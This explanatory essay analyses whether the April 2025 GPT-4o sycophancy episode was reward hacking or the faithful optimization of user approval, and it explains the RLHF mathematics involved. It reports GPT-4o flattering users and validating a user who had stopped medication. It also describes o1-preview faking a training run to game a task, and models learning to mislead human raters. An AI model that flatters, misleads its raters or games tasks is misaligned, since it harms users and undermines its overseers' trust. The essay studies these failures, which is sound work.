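# Whether the GPT-4o Sycophancy Episode Was Reward Hacking or Faithful Optimization of Approval

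## The April 2025 update and how it was trained

GPT-4o is a large language model that OpenAI added to its chatbot, ChatGPT, in May 2024. By April 2025 it was the default model, and about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. On 24 and 25 April OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their ideas excessively, and on 28 April the company began to withdraw the update. Both OpenAI and the press called the fault sycophancy, which here means pleasing or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy, candour or the user's interest.

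OpenAI trained the update partly on users' ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and what went wrong can be read in two ways. The exploitation reading is that the model earned high scores through flaws in the feedback, either because the automated scores didn't match what people like or because the answers misled the people who rated them. The faithful reading is that the model correctly learned what users approve of, and their approval was the wrong target.

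Both readings appear in published accounts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, describes the episode as reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits the feedback mechanism. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It comes closer to the faithful-optimization reading, reporting that OpenAI had relied too heavily on exchanges that users liked, and that users liked flattery.

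The right repair depends on which explanation is correct. If the scoring was mistaken, OpenAI could collect new ratings of the updated model's answers, correct the scores and train again. If users did approve of flattery, new ratings of the same kind would measure that approval more accurately but still reward flattery, so OpenAI would have to measure something else or give the ratings less weight. If raters were misled, asking them again would help only if they had since realized it.

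### Release and rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted on 2 May, gives the fullest account of the release. Such updates were routine, and OpenAI counted five major ones since GPT-4o's launch in ChatGPT. It expected this one to be subtle and did little to announce it. The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists changes to when the model saves memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and a "more proactive" manner in conversation.

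OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints followed immediately, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as expected. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that day that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", as CTV News' *ChatGPT update pulled for overly supportive behaviour* reported. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users got it on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one on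 2 May.

The rollback left some of the problem in place. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, and described its behaviour as more balanced. But Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. They write that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026.

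VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) recounts the best-known example of the behaviour, in which a Reddit user proposed selling "literal 'shit on a stick'" as a gag gift, and ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it. Another user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". In one of the more serious cases, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

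Users chose to post these exchanges, and in some of them the user was baiting the model. They show what the model would produce when pushed, but not how often it did so in ordinary use. However, OpenAI itself described more than flattery, writing that the model was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

The explanation for the update's sycophancy has to come from training, although the system prompt looked like a possible cause for a few days. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) compares the leaked prompts. The old one included the line "Try to match the user's vibe", and the new one, a stopgap, told the model to "avoid ungrounded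 or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" line was not the cause, and other observers noted that it had been there for much longer. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) stresses that OpenAI had not merely reworded the model's instructions but had shipped new model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds.

### The training loop

OpenAI starts with a base model, which has already learned to continue text from a very large body of writing. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI trains the model to imitate ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to a prompt, with no ideal response to copy. OpenAI scores these responses and adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring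 ones less likely, then repeats the process with more prompts.

The model in training is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses actions. A language model's policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. A reward signal is any score that training uses to raise or lower those probabilities. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines a reward function as a map from a prompt and a response to a single number. The update uses only that number, so if a warm, accurate answer scores well, the score doesn't record whether warmth or accuracy earned it.

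A common form of the training objective, which the same paper uses, is to maximize reward while limiting how far the policy drifts from a fixed reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward, KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. When $\beta$ is small, training can move the policy far from where it began if doing so raises the reward. OpenAI has not said whether it used such a penalty for the April update.

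OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals. It says it tries to reward answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow the Model Spec (its public document on intended behaviour, which includes an instruction not to be sycophantic), and that users like. OpenAI wrote that the choice of signals and their relative weights shapes the model's final behaviour.

An example with invented numbers shows why the weights matter. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer about the cereal cafe at 0.8 and a flattering answer at 0.5, while a signal based on user feedback scores them at 0.4 and 0.9. If the total is a weighted average with 80% on the main signal, the candid answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. At equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. The order flips once the main signal's share falls below 62.5%, even though each signal's scores stay the same.

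### From a thumbs-up to a reward

Training needs far more scores than people could supply by hand, so developers train a second model to predict what people would say. This is a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction: take a language model, and replace its usual output with a layer that produces one number. The training data are pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference between two scores into a probability of preference:

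$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

The resulting score, called the learned reward, predicts approval, which is the rating or preference that users express when they see a response. Approval can itself differ from user interest, which is what benefits the user over time, judged with full information. For example, a person may give a thumbs-up to praise for a business plan and lose money on the plan a year later. In the simplest form of the exploitation reading, the failure was a gap between learned reward and approval, while in the faithful reading it was a gap between approval and user interest.

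A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer rather than comparing two, and users leave far more answers unrated than rated. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the click from single rated answers, which he calls unusual but feasible. OpenAI has said only that the April update "introduced an additional reward signal" based on thumbs data.

Meta published a worked example of the technique in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. The team assembled a million examples, oversampled so that 10% carried a heart, and trained a model to estimate the probability of a heart from the response and up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. That estimate was one of three rewards. The other two, for helpfulness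 and safety, came from models trained on expert annotators' judgments.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had used thumbs data in training before April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a note on OpenAI's post of the same name, Willison was surprised that the company seemed to be using the data this way for the first time after collecting it for years. Yet *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's short explanation of 29 April, mentions this kind of feedback as part of how the company teaches its models in general. Both can be true if OpenAI used the clicks differently for earlier versions, for instance to select training examples, but it has not said whether it did.

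The thumbs signal was only one part of the update, which also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes weakened the company's primary reward signal, which it has never described but says had been limiting sycophancy.

### Checks before launch

OpenAI's review of a candidate model had four parts. Offline evaluations tested the model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. In spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked to the model and judged whether it felt right. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, along with answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and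 health. For frontier models, OpenAI also tested for severe risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and used red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

The last part was a small A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares what they do. Because assignment is random, a difference between large groups most likely comes from the product. When Han and colleagues tested their models, each version answered at least a million prompts, and the share of responses that received a heart rose from 0.1% with the ordinary model to 0.128% with the one trained most heavily on hearts. That is about 280 extra hearts per million prompts, too large a difference to attribute to chance. An A/B test is only as informative as what it measures, and OpenAI measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons,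 and patterns of usage.

OpenAI did not specifically measure sycophancy in this review. It was researching related matters such as emotional reliance, but had not built that research into the release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had already developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

The spot checks produced the closest thing to a warning. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's engineers narrowed many versions of the update to a handful, and the A/B test favoured one they called HH. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off, and three employees told the reporters that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, some testers found the model "slightly off", some worried more about tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Perhaps the team's worry never reached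 the formal review as a concern about sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI set the doubts aside and launched because of the A/B results.

### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI has not published the weights of the reward signals or described the primary signal. It has released no ablations, which are experiments that retrain or retest a system with one component removed or changed to measure that component's effect. It has also released no rating data that would show how many clicks went into the new signal, what kinds of conversation they came from, or how much more often users gave a thumbs-up to a flattering answer than to a candid one. It has described the A/B results only in words, without publishing the figures.

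The Meta paper is an example of what such a disclosure could look like. Han and colleagues trained three models identically except for the weight on hearts, which they set at 0, 0.1 and 0.3, while helpfulness stayed at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. They could therefore attribute the differences between the models to that weight, including drops in the helpfulness score of about 4% at 0.1 and 16% at 0.3. Nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of the thumbs signal on GPT-4o from that of the memory changes, the fresher data or the combination. OpenAI says only that each change "may have played a part".

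According to Georgetown Law, as of July 2025 OpenAI had not published the technical details of its fixes or the internal benchmarks it uses to decide on releases, nor had it arranged for independent verification of the fixes. It was also still unclear who approved the April update and by what process.

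## What calling it reward hacking would mean

Reward hacking has no single definition, but in most versions training raises a model's score while the outcome the developer wanted gets worse or fails to improve. DeepMind (2020) used the term specification gaming for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended result, like a student who copies the right answers instead of learning the material. In the standard AI example, a program trained on a boat-racing game circled the checkpoints endlessly because this earned more points than finishing the course. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) lists both the boat and sycophancy as cases of specification gaming. It uses a separate term, reward tampering, for a model that alters its own training process, and nothing in OpenAI's account of the April update suggests tampering.

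In this loose sense, the April update was reward hacking, because OpenAI wrote in its Model Spec that the model should not be sycophantic, and training on OpenAI's reward signals made it more so. But the label applies whether or not the scores accurately predicted what users like. Stricter definitions differ on what counts as reward hacking, so part of the disagreement about GPT-4o is only about which definition to use. The rest is a factual disagreement about where the error entered between the user's interest and the score.

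### Two formal definitions

The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. It compares two reward functions. The true reward stands for what the developer wants, and the proxy is the score that training uses in its place. Write $J^{*}(\pi)$ for the true reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average, and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if some change of policy, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward:

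$$\hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J^{*}(\pi') < J^{*}(\pi)$$

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a three-room house. The owner values each clean room at one point, but the robot's score counts only the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its score rises from 0 to 1, while the value to the owner falls from 2 to 1.

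Almost every proxy fails this test. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies that may choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Language models do choose at random, so this result applies to them. Even a proxy that ranks individual answers correctly can be hackable. In an invented example, a candid answer about the cereal cafe is worth 1 to the user, a lukewarm answer 0.9 and a flattering answer 0, while the proxy scores them at 1, 0.4 and 0. A policy that always gives the lukewarm answer earns 0.4 from the proxy, and one that tosses a coin between candour and flattery earns 0.5 on average. Switching to the coin toss raises the proxy reward but cuts the average value to the user from 0.9 to 0.5.

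Under this definition, both readings of the April update count as reward hacking. If users' interests are the true reward and the learned reward is the proxy, then on either reading the proxy rose and the true reward fell.

If approval is the true reward, however, accurately learned flattery is not reward hacking, because the policy improved on that reward. The verdict changes with the choice of true reward, even though the facts about GPT-4o stay the same. OpenAI tried to reward several things, and what users like was only one of them. That is a good reason to judge the update against something broader than approval, but it doesn't establish whether the scores were accurate.

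Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the earlier definition too restrictive. They also argue that hacking needs a proxy that was reasonable to begin with. A developer who trained a model on the true reward with its sign reversed would get terrible behaviour, but the fault would lie in an absurd target. Their definition therefore starts from a base policy, such as the model before this round of training, and sets two conditions:

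$$\mathrm{corr}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(\hat r, r^{*}) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad J^{*}(\pi) < J^{*}(\pi_{\text{base}})$$

The first condition for reward hacking is that the proxy $\hat r$ and the true reward $r^{*}$ are positively correlated across the base policy's responses. The second is that training on the proxy lowers true reward below the base policy's level, so even a small improvement in true reward rules out reward hacking.

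Their traffic simulation shows both conditions. A designer who wants shorter commutes might reward self-driving cars for the average speed of traffic, because faster traffic usually means shorter commutes. After training on speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely but left the cars on the ramps unable to merge.

The only evidence that the April update met the correlation condition is OpenAI's remark that the thumbs signal was "often useful" because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". This suggests a positive correlation overall, but it concerns thumbs-down, while the worry about flattery concerns thumbs-up. Users who reject broken code could also make the signal look sound on average even if, in conversations about personal decisions, users gave thumbs-up to the worse answers from the start. In those conversations the signal would have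 been a bad target, and the result would not count as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

OpenAI's withdrawal of the update suggests that it fell below its predecessor on $J^{*}$, but doesn't prove it, because $J^{*}$ is an average over all conversations, including those about science and mathematics. An update that helped many people with equations and harmed fewer people by validating bad decisions could still score higher than its predecessor, depending on how heavily the harms count. OpenAI has published nothing that would settle this.

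Even if the update met both conditions, either reading could still be right. The correlation between learned reward and user interest can break down because the reward model scores unfamiliar responses incorrectly, or because users keep rewarding warmth after it stops doing them any good.

Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment with language models covers only the first kind of breakdown. They used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. When they trained on the proxy with no penalty for leaving the base policy, the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. With the usual KL penalty at its best setting, it rose to 16.81. Both rewards were models of human preference, so the experiment could detect a gap between two predictions of what people like, but not one between what people like and what is good for them.

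### Exploiting a reward and cheating at a task

The word "hacking" also suggests a model that looks for a trick. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes that behavior, task gaming, from misspecified-reward exploitation. In task gaming, a model cheats at a task it was given in words, whether or not training ever rewarded the cheating. Misspecified-reward exploitation, the sense that matters here, occurs when a model in training earns high reward through a strategy its developers would have preferred not to reward.

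One of the post's examples of task gaming comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Its researchers asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what it did. After several failed attempts, o1-preview made the script copy an existing model and add random noise to the weights, to simulate the effect of training.

The post classes sycophancy as misspecified-reward exploitation and gives the example of a preference model "more partial to sycophancy than developers intended". GPT-4o's behaviour fits this category. A user who asks about a cereal cafe has not set a test that the model could cheat on. The model also doesn't need to know anything about its scores to flatter users, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely whatever the model represents internally. According to the post, the distinction would be less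 clear for a model that had worked out how its training assigned reward and cared about getting it, but its author knew of no such model, and OpenAI has not indicated that GPT-4o was one.

The post's category still covers both readings, because it depends on what the developers intended. A preference model can reward sycophancy too much because it mispredicts the raters' preferences, or because the raters themselves favor sycophantic responses.

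Other definitions depend on words like "loophole" and "artifact". *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes hacking as maximizing the proxy "by exploiting loopholes", which may lie in the task's context or in the reward model. A reward model that predicted thumbs-up perfectly would have no loophole as a predictor of thumbs-up but a large one as a measure of user interest, so whether optimizing it counts as hacking again depends on the choice of true reward.

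*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classifies sycophancy as feature-level exploitation, in which a policy amplifies surface traits that correlate with high scores but do not improve performance on the task. It puts padding an answer with extra words in the same class. The comparison is apt if raters reward agreement only because it tends to accompany good answers. If raters want the agreement itself, the reward model has recorded their preference correctly.

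*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) comes closest to separating the two readings, although it classifies both as reward hacking. The mechanisms it lists include learned-reward exploitation, which matches the simplest form of the exploitation reading, and "under-investment in unmeasured quality dimensions", which could describe the faithful reading. On the faithful reading, the model became less candid because it was trained on ratings that gave no credit for candour.

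### The case for the label

Georgetown Law bases the reward hacking label on two facts from OpenAI's account: OpenAI added a new thumbs signal, and the primary signal weakened. The brief infers that the system stopped learning to help customers and instead learned to please them immediately, which it describes as the AI exploiting the feedback mechanism "to maximize superficial approval".

These facts show that the target was wrong. OpenAI chose the signals and their weights, and following the changed weights doesn't by itself mean the policy found a flaw in any signal. The brief contains no evidence that the reward model overrated the new responses, or that users gave a thumbs-up because the responses fooled them. If anything, its wording suggests faithful optimization, since a policy that maximizes superficial approval does get approval. The brief defines sycophancy partly as tailoring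 responses to exploit quirks in human evaluators. That definition would be relevant if the brief showed which quirks were at work in April, but it doesn't.

Emmett Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive for a few days in November 2023, went further, arguing that training on user feedback was misguided and would inevitably lead to more problems of this kind. He wrote that imitating good responses teaches a model to go through the motions, while too much reinforcement learning leads it to find shortcuts to whatever the signal rewards. When the signal comes from mathematics problems, the shortcut is a technically correct answer that doesn't hold up, which he thought tolerable, but when it comes from user metrics, the model "will TRY TO HACK OUR MINDS".

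Unlike Georgetown Law, Shear names a mechanism: taken literally, the model manipulates the people who rate it. The April update would then fit the exploitation reading. But he offers this as a forecast about a whole class of training signals, with no data on the April ratings. The forecast would also look correct if users simply enjoyed the praise, because a model trained hard to earn thumbs-up will become very good at earning them whether it distorts users' judgment or gives them what they want.

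OpenAI's long account of 2 May never uses the term reward hacking. In its first explanation, on 29 April, OpenAI promised to revise how it uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", which would be a fix to the training target. Writers on sycophancy often also treat it as a problem with the target. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes it as approval-seeking that training instils, and concludes that developers need to change the objective because better instructions won't be enough. None of this proves that the April scores were accurate, because a company can have both a poor target and a faulty reward model.

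### Where the flaw can lie

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) offers a better way to divide the question by distinguishing three rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). $R^{\text{train}}$ is the automatic score that training uses, $R^{\text{human}}$ is the rating that people give, usually in limited time, and $R^{*}$ is what the developer wants, which in the paper's experiments is a correct answer or a working program. For GPT-4o, the counterparts are the learned reward, approval and user interest.

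The flaw may be a mismatch between the learned reward and approval, in which case the reward model mispredicts how users would rate responses. It learned from ratings of earlier responses, and training may have pushed the policy toward responses unlike any of those. Perhaps a little praise went with thumbs-up in the old data, and the reward model gave even higher scores to praise so excessive that it irritated users. Wen and colleagues consider this the less harmful kind of exploitation, because people can recognize such responses as bad and reject them.

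If the learned reward is accurate, the flaw is that approval diverges from users' interests, which can happen in two ways. In one, the response deceives or manipulates raters into approving. A user may give a thumbs-up to "genius" because she takes it for an honest assessment of her business plan. Or the response may influence her through her mood or her attachment to the chatbot, so that her rating no longer reflects her judgment of the answer. A response can deceive a rater in this sense without the model intending it. Wen and colleagues found that ordinary training can produce such deception on tasks with a checkable answer.

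In the other form, raters sincerely approve of something that is not in their interest. This user knows that the chatbot is being nice to her and likes it. Her thumbs-up accurately reflects what she wants at that moment, even if she later comes to rely on a chatbot that never disagrees with her. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* examines how training can strengthen a preference for agreement already present in such ratings.

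Sincere approval falls under the faithful reading. Mispredicted and misled approval both fall under the exploitation reading, because in both cases the feedback did not match what the rater really thought of the response.

A rater's approval is sincere if she would still give it knowing the relevant facts. If she would take back her thumbs-up after reading a candid assessment of the same plan, or after learning that the model praises nearly every plan, the response misled her. Many real ratings will fall between these cases, since people often half-believe a compliment, so it is more realistic to ask how much of the approval would remain if raters knew those facts.

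Formal accounts of sycophancy can hide these differences. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that sycophancy is a predictable result of training, given that a sycophantic response is more likely than an honest but disagreeable one to be labelled "preferred". The derivation holds whether the label comes from a human annotator or a preference model, so it leaves open whether people preferred the response or a model wrongly predicted that they would.

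### A worked example

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the reward model predicts that users who rate the old version's responses will give a thumbs-up 70% of the time, and that this prediction is correct. After training, it predicts 85% for the new version. OpenAI then collects fresh ratings of the new responses from the same kinds of users, on the same kinds of prompts. The predicted gain of 15 points splits into two parts:

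$$\underbrace{85 - 70}_{\text{predicted gain}} = \underbrace{(\text{fresh} - 70)}_{\text{change in approval}} + \underbrace{(85 - \text{fresh})}_{\text{error in learned reward}}$$

| Fresh thumbs-up rate | Change in approval | Error in learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | −4 points | 19 points |
| 78% | +8 points | 7 points |
| 84% | +14 points | 1 point |

If approval among fresh users is 66%, they like the new version less than the old one, so the whole predicted gain was an error and the policy exploited the learned reward. If approval is 84%, the learned reward tracked it almost perfectly. If, in that case, independent judges with full information and some months of hindsight find that the share of responses that served the user fell from 65% to 50%, the flaw must lie in using approval as a measure of user interest. If approval is 78%, 8 points of the predicted gain were real approval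 and 7 were error, so the episode partly fits both readings.

The result depends on how many fresh ratings are collected and who gives them. With 1,000 ratings, the uncertainty is about two and a half points either way, so the sample can distinguish 78% from 85% but not 84% from 85%. Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down may also differ from everyone else, so a result of 66% from a paid panel might only show that panels are harder to please than the users who supplied the original ratings.

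Fresh ratings alone also cannot separate misled approval from sincere approval, because a user whom the response has fooled and a user who simply likes praise both give a thumbs-up and count toward the 84%. Adding the judges' finding doesn't help, since users could be worse off in either case. Someone would have to show the raters a candid assessment of each plan and ask them again. If approval of the new version then drops from 84% to 70% while approval of the old version stays at 70%, the entire gain came from raters who didn't know what they were approving. If approval of the new version only drops to 83%, nearly all of the gain was sincere. Even this test is imperfect, because a person who has just read that her plan is weak may withdraw her approval out of embarrassment, or may have changed her mind about what she wants from a chatbot.

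OpenAI probably has the data for the first step. Its A/B test before launch recorded thumbs ratings from users of the new version. If OpenAI used a reward model trained on thumbs ratings, that model could score the same responses. Comparing the predicted thumbs-up rate with the actual one would show how much of the predicted gain was the reward model's error.

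## How training amplifies a slight preference for agreement

Reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. So the April reward may have favoured flattery only slightly, either because users liked it or because a reward model mispredicted what they liked. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia work out the mathematics in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML. They study cases in which a user states or implies a false belief and the model endorses it. In one of their prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. A sycophantic answer agrees, while a corrective one explains why the belief is wrong.

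### From reward to behaviour

In the KL-penalized training objective from the first section, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the model before reinforcement learning and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. If training could set the probability of every response freely, the best policy would be

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{t\,\hat r(x,y)}}{Z_t(x)}, \qquad t = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

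This formula multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Dividing by $Z_t(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tilt strength $t$ is larger when the penalty is weaker, so training can shift the model further toward high-scoring responses. Real training algorithms only approximate this solution.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user believes a soggy cereal cafe will make money, and that 30% of the starting model's answers agree with him while 70% are candid. When raters compare an agreeing answer with a candid one, they choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.5. If every agreeing answer scores 0.5 and every candid answer scores 0, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.5t}$:

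| Tilt strength | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 41% |
| 2 | 2.72 | 54% |
| 4 | 7.39 | 76% |

A model that copied the raters' choices would agree 62% of the time. At a tilt strength of 4, the trained model agrees more often, because training maximizes the reward rather than matching the rate at which raters prefer agreement.

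With a strong tilt, an even slighter preference can have a similar effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate that a shift in raters' preferences from 50% to 53% produces a reward gap of about 0.12. In the cereal cafe example, that gap would raise agreement from 30% to 41% at a tilt strength of 4, about as much as the 62% preference does at a strength of 1. They study raters who work under stress and offer their figures as an illustration, without data from any deployed model.

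Real answers don't fall into two groups with identical scores, so Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result, their Theorem 1. Let $g(x,y)$ measure any behaviour of interest, for instance 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Training changes the average of $g$ by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{t\,\hat r}\big)}{Z_t(x)}$$

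The covariance is positive when the starting model's answers that agree with the user tend to have a larger exponential weight than its other answers. A developer could therefore predict the direction of the change before training by sampling answers from the starting model and scoring them.

For a yes-or-no behaviour such as agreement, the right-hand side becomes

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,\big(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\big)}{Z_t(x)}$$

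where $p$ is the share of the starting model's answers that agree, and each $m$ is the average of $e^{t\hat r}$ within one group of answers. At a tilt strength of 1, the example gives $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.65 / 1.19$, or about 0.11, which is the rise of 11 points from 30% to 41%.

Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, training adds little agreement if the starting model almost never agrees. With the same gap of 0.5 and a tilt strength of 4, a model that agreed 1% of the time would end up agreeing 7% of the time. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model is nearly immune to this amplification if it is confident of the facts whatever the user believes. Amplification is probably more likely with advice on a business plan than with a question about muscle and fat, because a model that knows the facts can still judge the plan in many ways.

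When the tilt is weak, the sign of the change depends only on average rewards. Agreement becomes more common if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat r \mid \text{agrees}\big] > \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat r \mid \text{corrects}\big]$$

Under a strong tilt, this mean-gap condition can give the wrong direction for the change in agreement, because the exponential gives the highest scores most of the influence. Suppose every corrective answer scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Agreeing answers average only 0.3, and at a tilt strength of 0.5 agreement falls from 30% to 26%. At a strength of 2 it rises to 71%, almost entirely because of the few high-scoring answers. A reward that penalized flattery on average could still have promoted it in April if a few flattering answers had scored extremely well.

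### From raters to reward

The formulas so far treat the reward as given. To trace a preference for agreement back to raters, Shapira and colleagues consider pairs of one agreeing answer $y_1$ and one corrective answer $y_0$, since only these mixed pairs pit agreement against correction. If $P$ is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer, their measure of bias is the average log-odds over such pairs:

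$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

Theorem 4 covers the ideal case, in which the raters' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly. The mean reward gap between agreeing and corrective answers then has the same sign as $B$, and the proof shows that the gap equals $B$. For the cereal cafe, $B$ is $\log(62/38)$, or about 0.5.

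Raters can choose agreement in most comparisons and still have a negative $B$. Suppose that for nine in ten agreeing answers, 60% of raters prefer the answer to a correction. The tenth endorses something dangerous, and only 1% prefer it. Agreement wins about 54% of comparisons, but $B$ is −0.09 because a near-unanimous rejection lowers $B$ much more than a mild preference raises it. A reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would, on average, score agreement lower than correction.

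Theorem 5 allows the reward model to make mistakes. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average difference, on mixed pairs, between the real preference probability and the one that the reward model predicts, and suppose all these probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Writing $\Delta$ for the mean reward gap, the inequality behind the theorem gives

$$\big|\Delta(x) - B(x)\big| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

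The theorem states only how far the error can push the gap below $B$, but the bound used in its proof also limits how far the error can push the gap above $B$. If every probability lies between 20% and 80%, an average error of 3 percentage points can move the gap by at most 0.19, so raters with a bias of 0.5 would produce a gap between 0.31 and 0.69. A larger error could create a gap without any bias. If raters were evenly split on every pair and the reward model predicted that they would choose agreement 62% of the time, that 12-point error would produce a gap of about 0.5.

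Error in fitting scores to raters' preferences can also hide a bias. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with two agreeing and two corrective answers, in which the raters' preferences are too inconsistent for any single set of scores to reproduce. The raters favor agreement, with a bias of +0.32, but the best-fitting scores have a gap of −0.07. Training on those scores would therefore make the model slightly less sycophantic, at least under a weak tilt.

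The gap in the learned reward is therefore the raters' bias plus an error, which gives a formal test of part of the dispute over GPT-4o. If $B$ accounts for the gap, the policy learned what people approved of. If $B$ is zero or negative and the gap is still positive, the flattery was rewarded because of errors in the reward model, which is the simplest form of the exploitation reading. However, $B$ measures only what raters chose, not why, so like fresh ratings it can't separate misled approval from sincere approval.

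Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy acts as "a feature of the preference distribution rather than a failure". Their theorems support the claim that sycophancy can arise without any failure in the reward model. The theorems don't show that such failures are rare or unimportant in practice, because the main analysis assumes unlimited preference data and a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models have neither, and that the resulting errors could change the predicted effects.

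### What public reward models prefer

To test whether learned rewards favour agreement in practice, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from SycophancyEval, a public test set, in versions that put pressure on the model. In some, the user suggests a wrong answer. In others, the user responds to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

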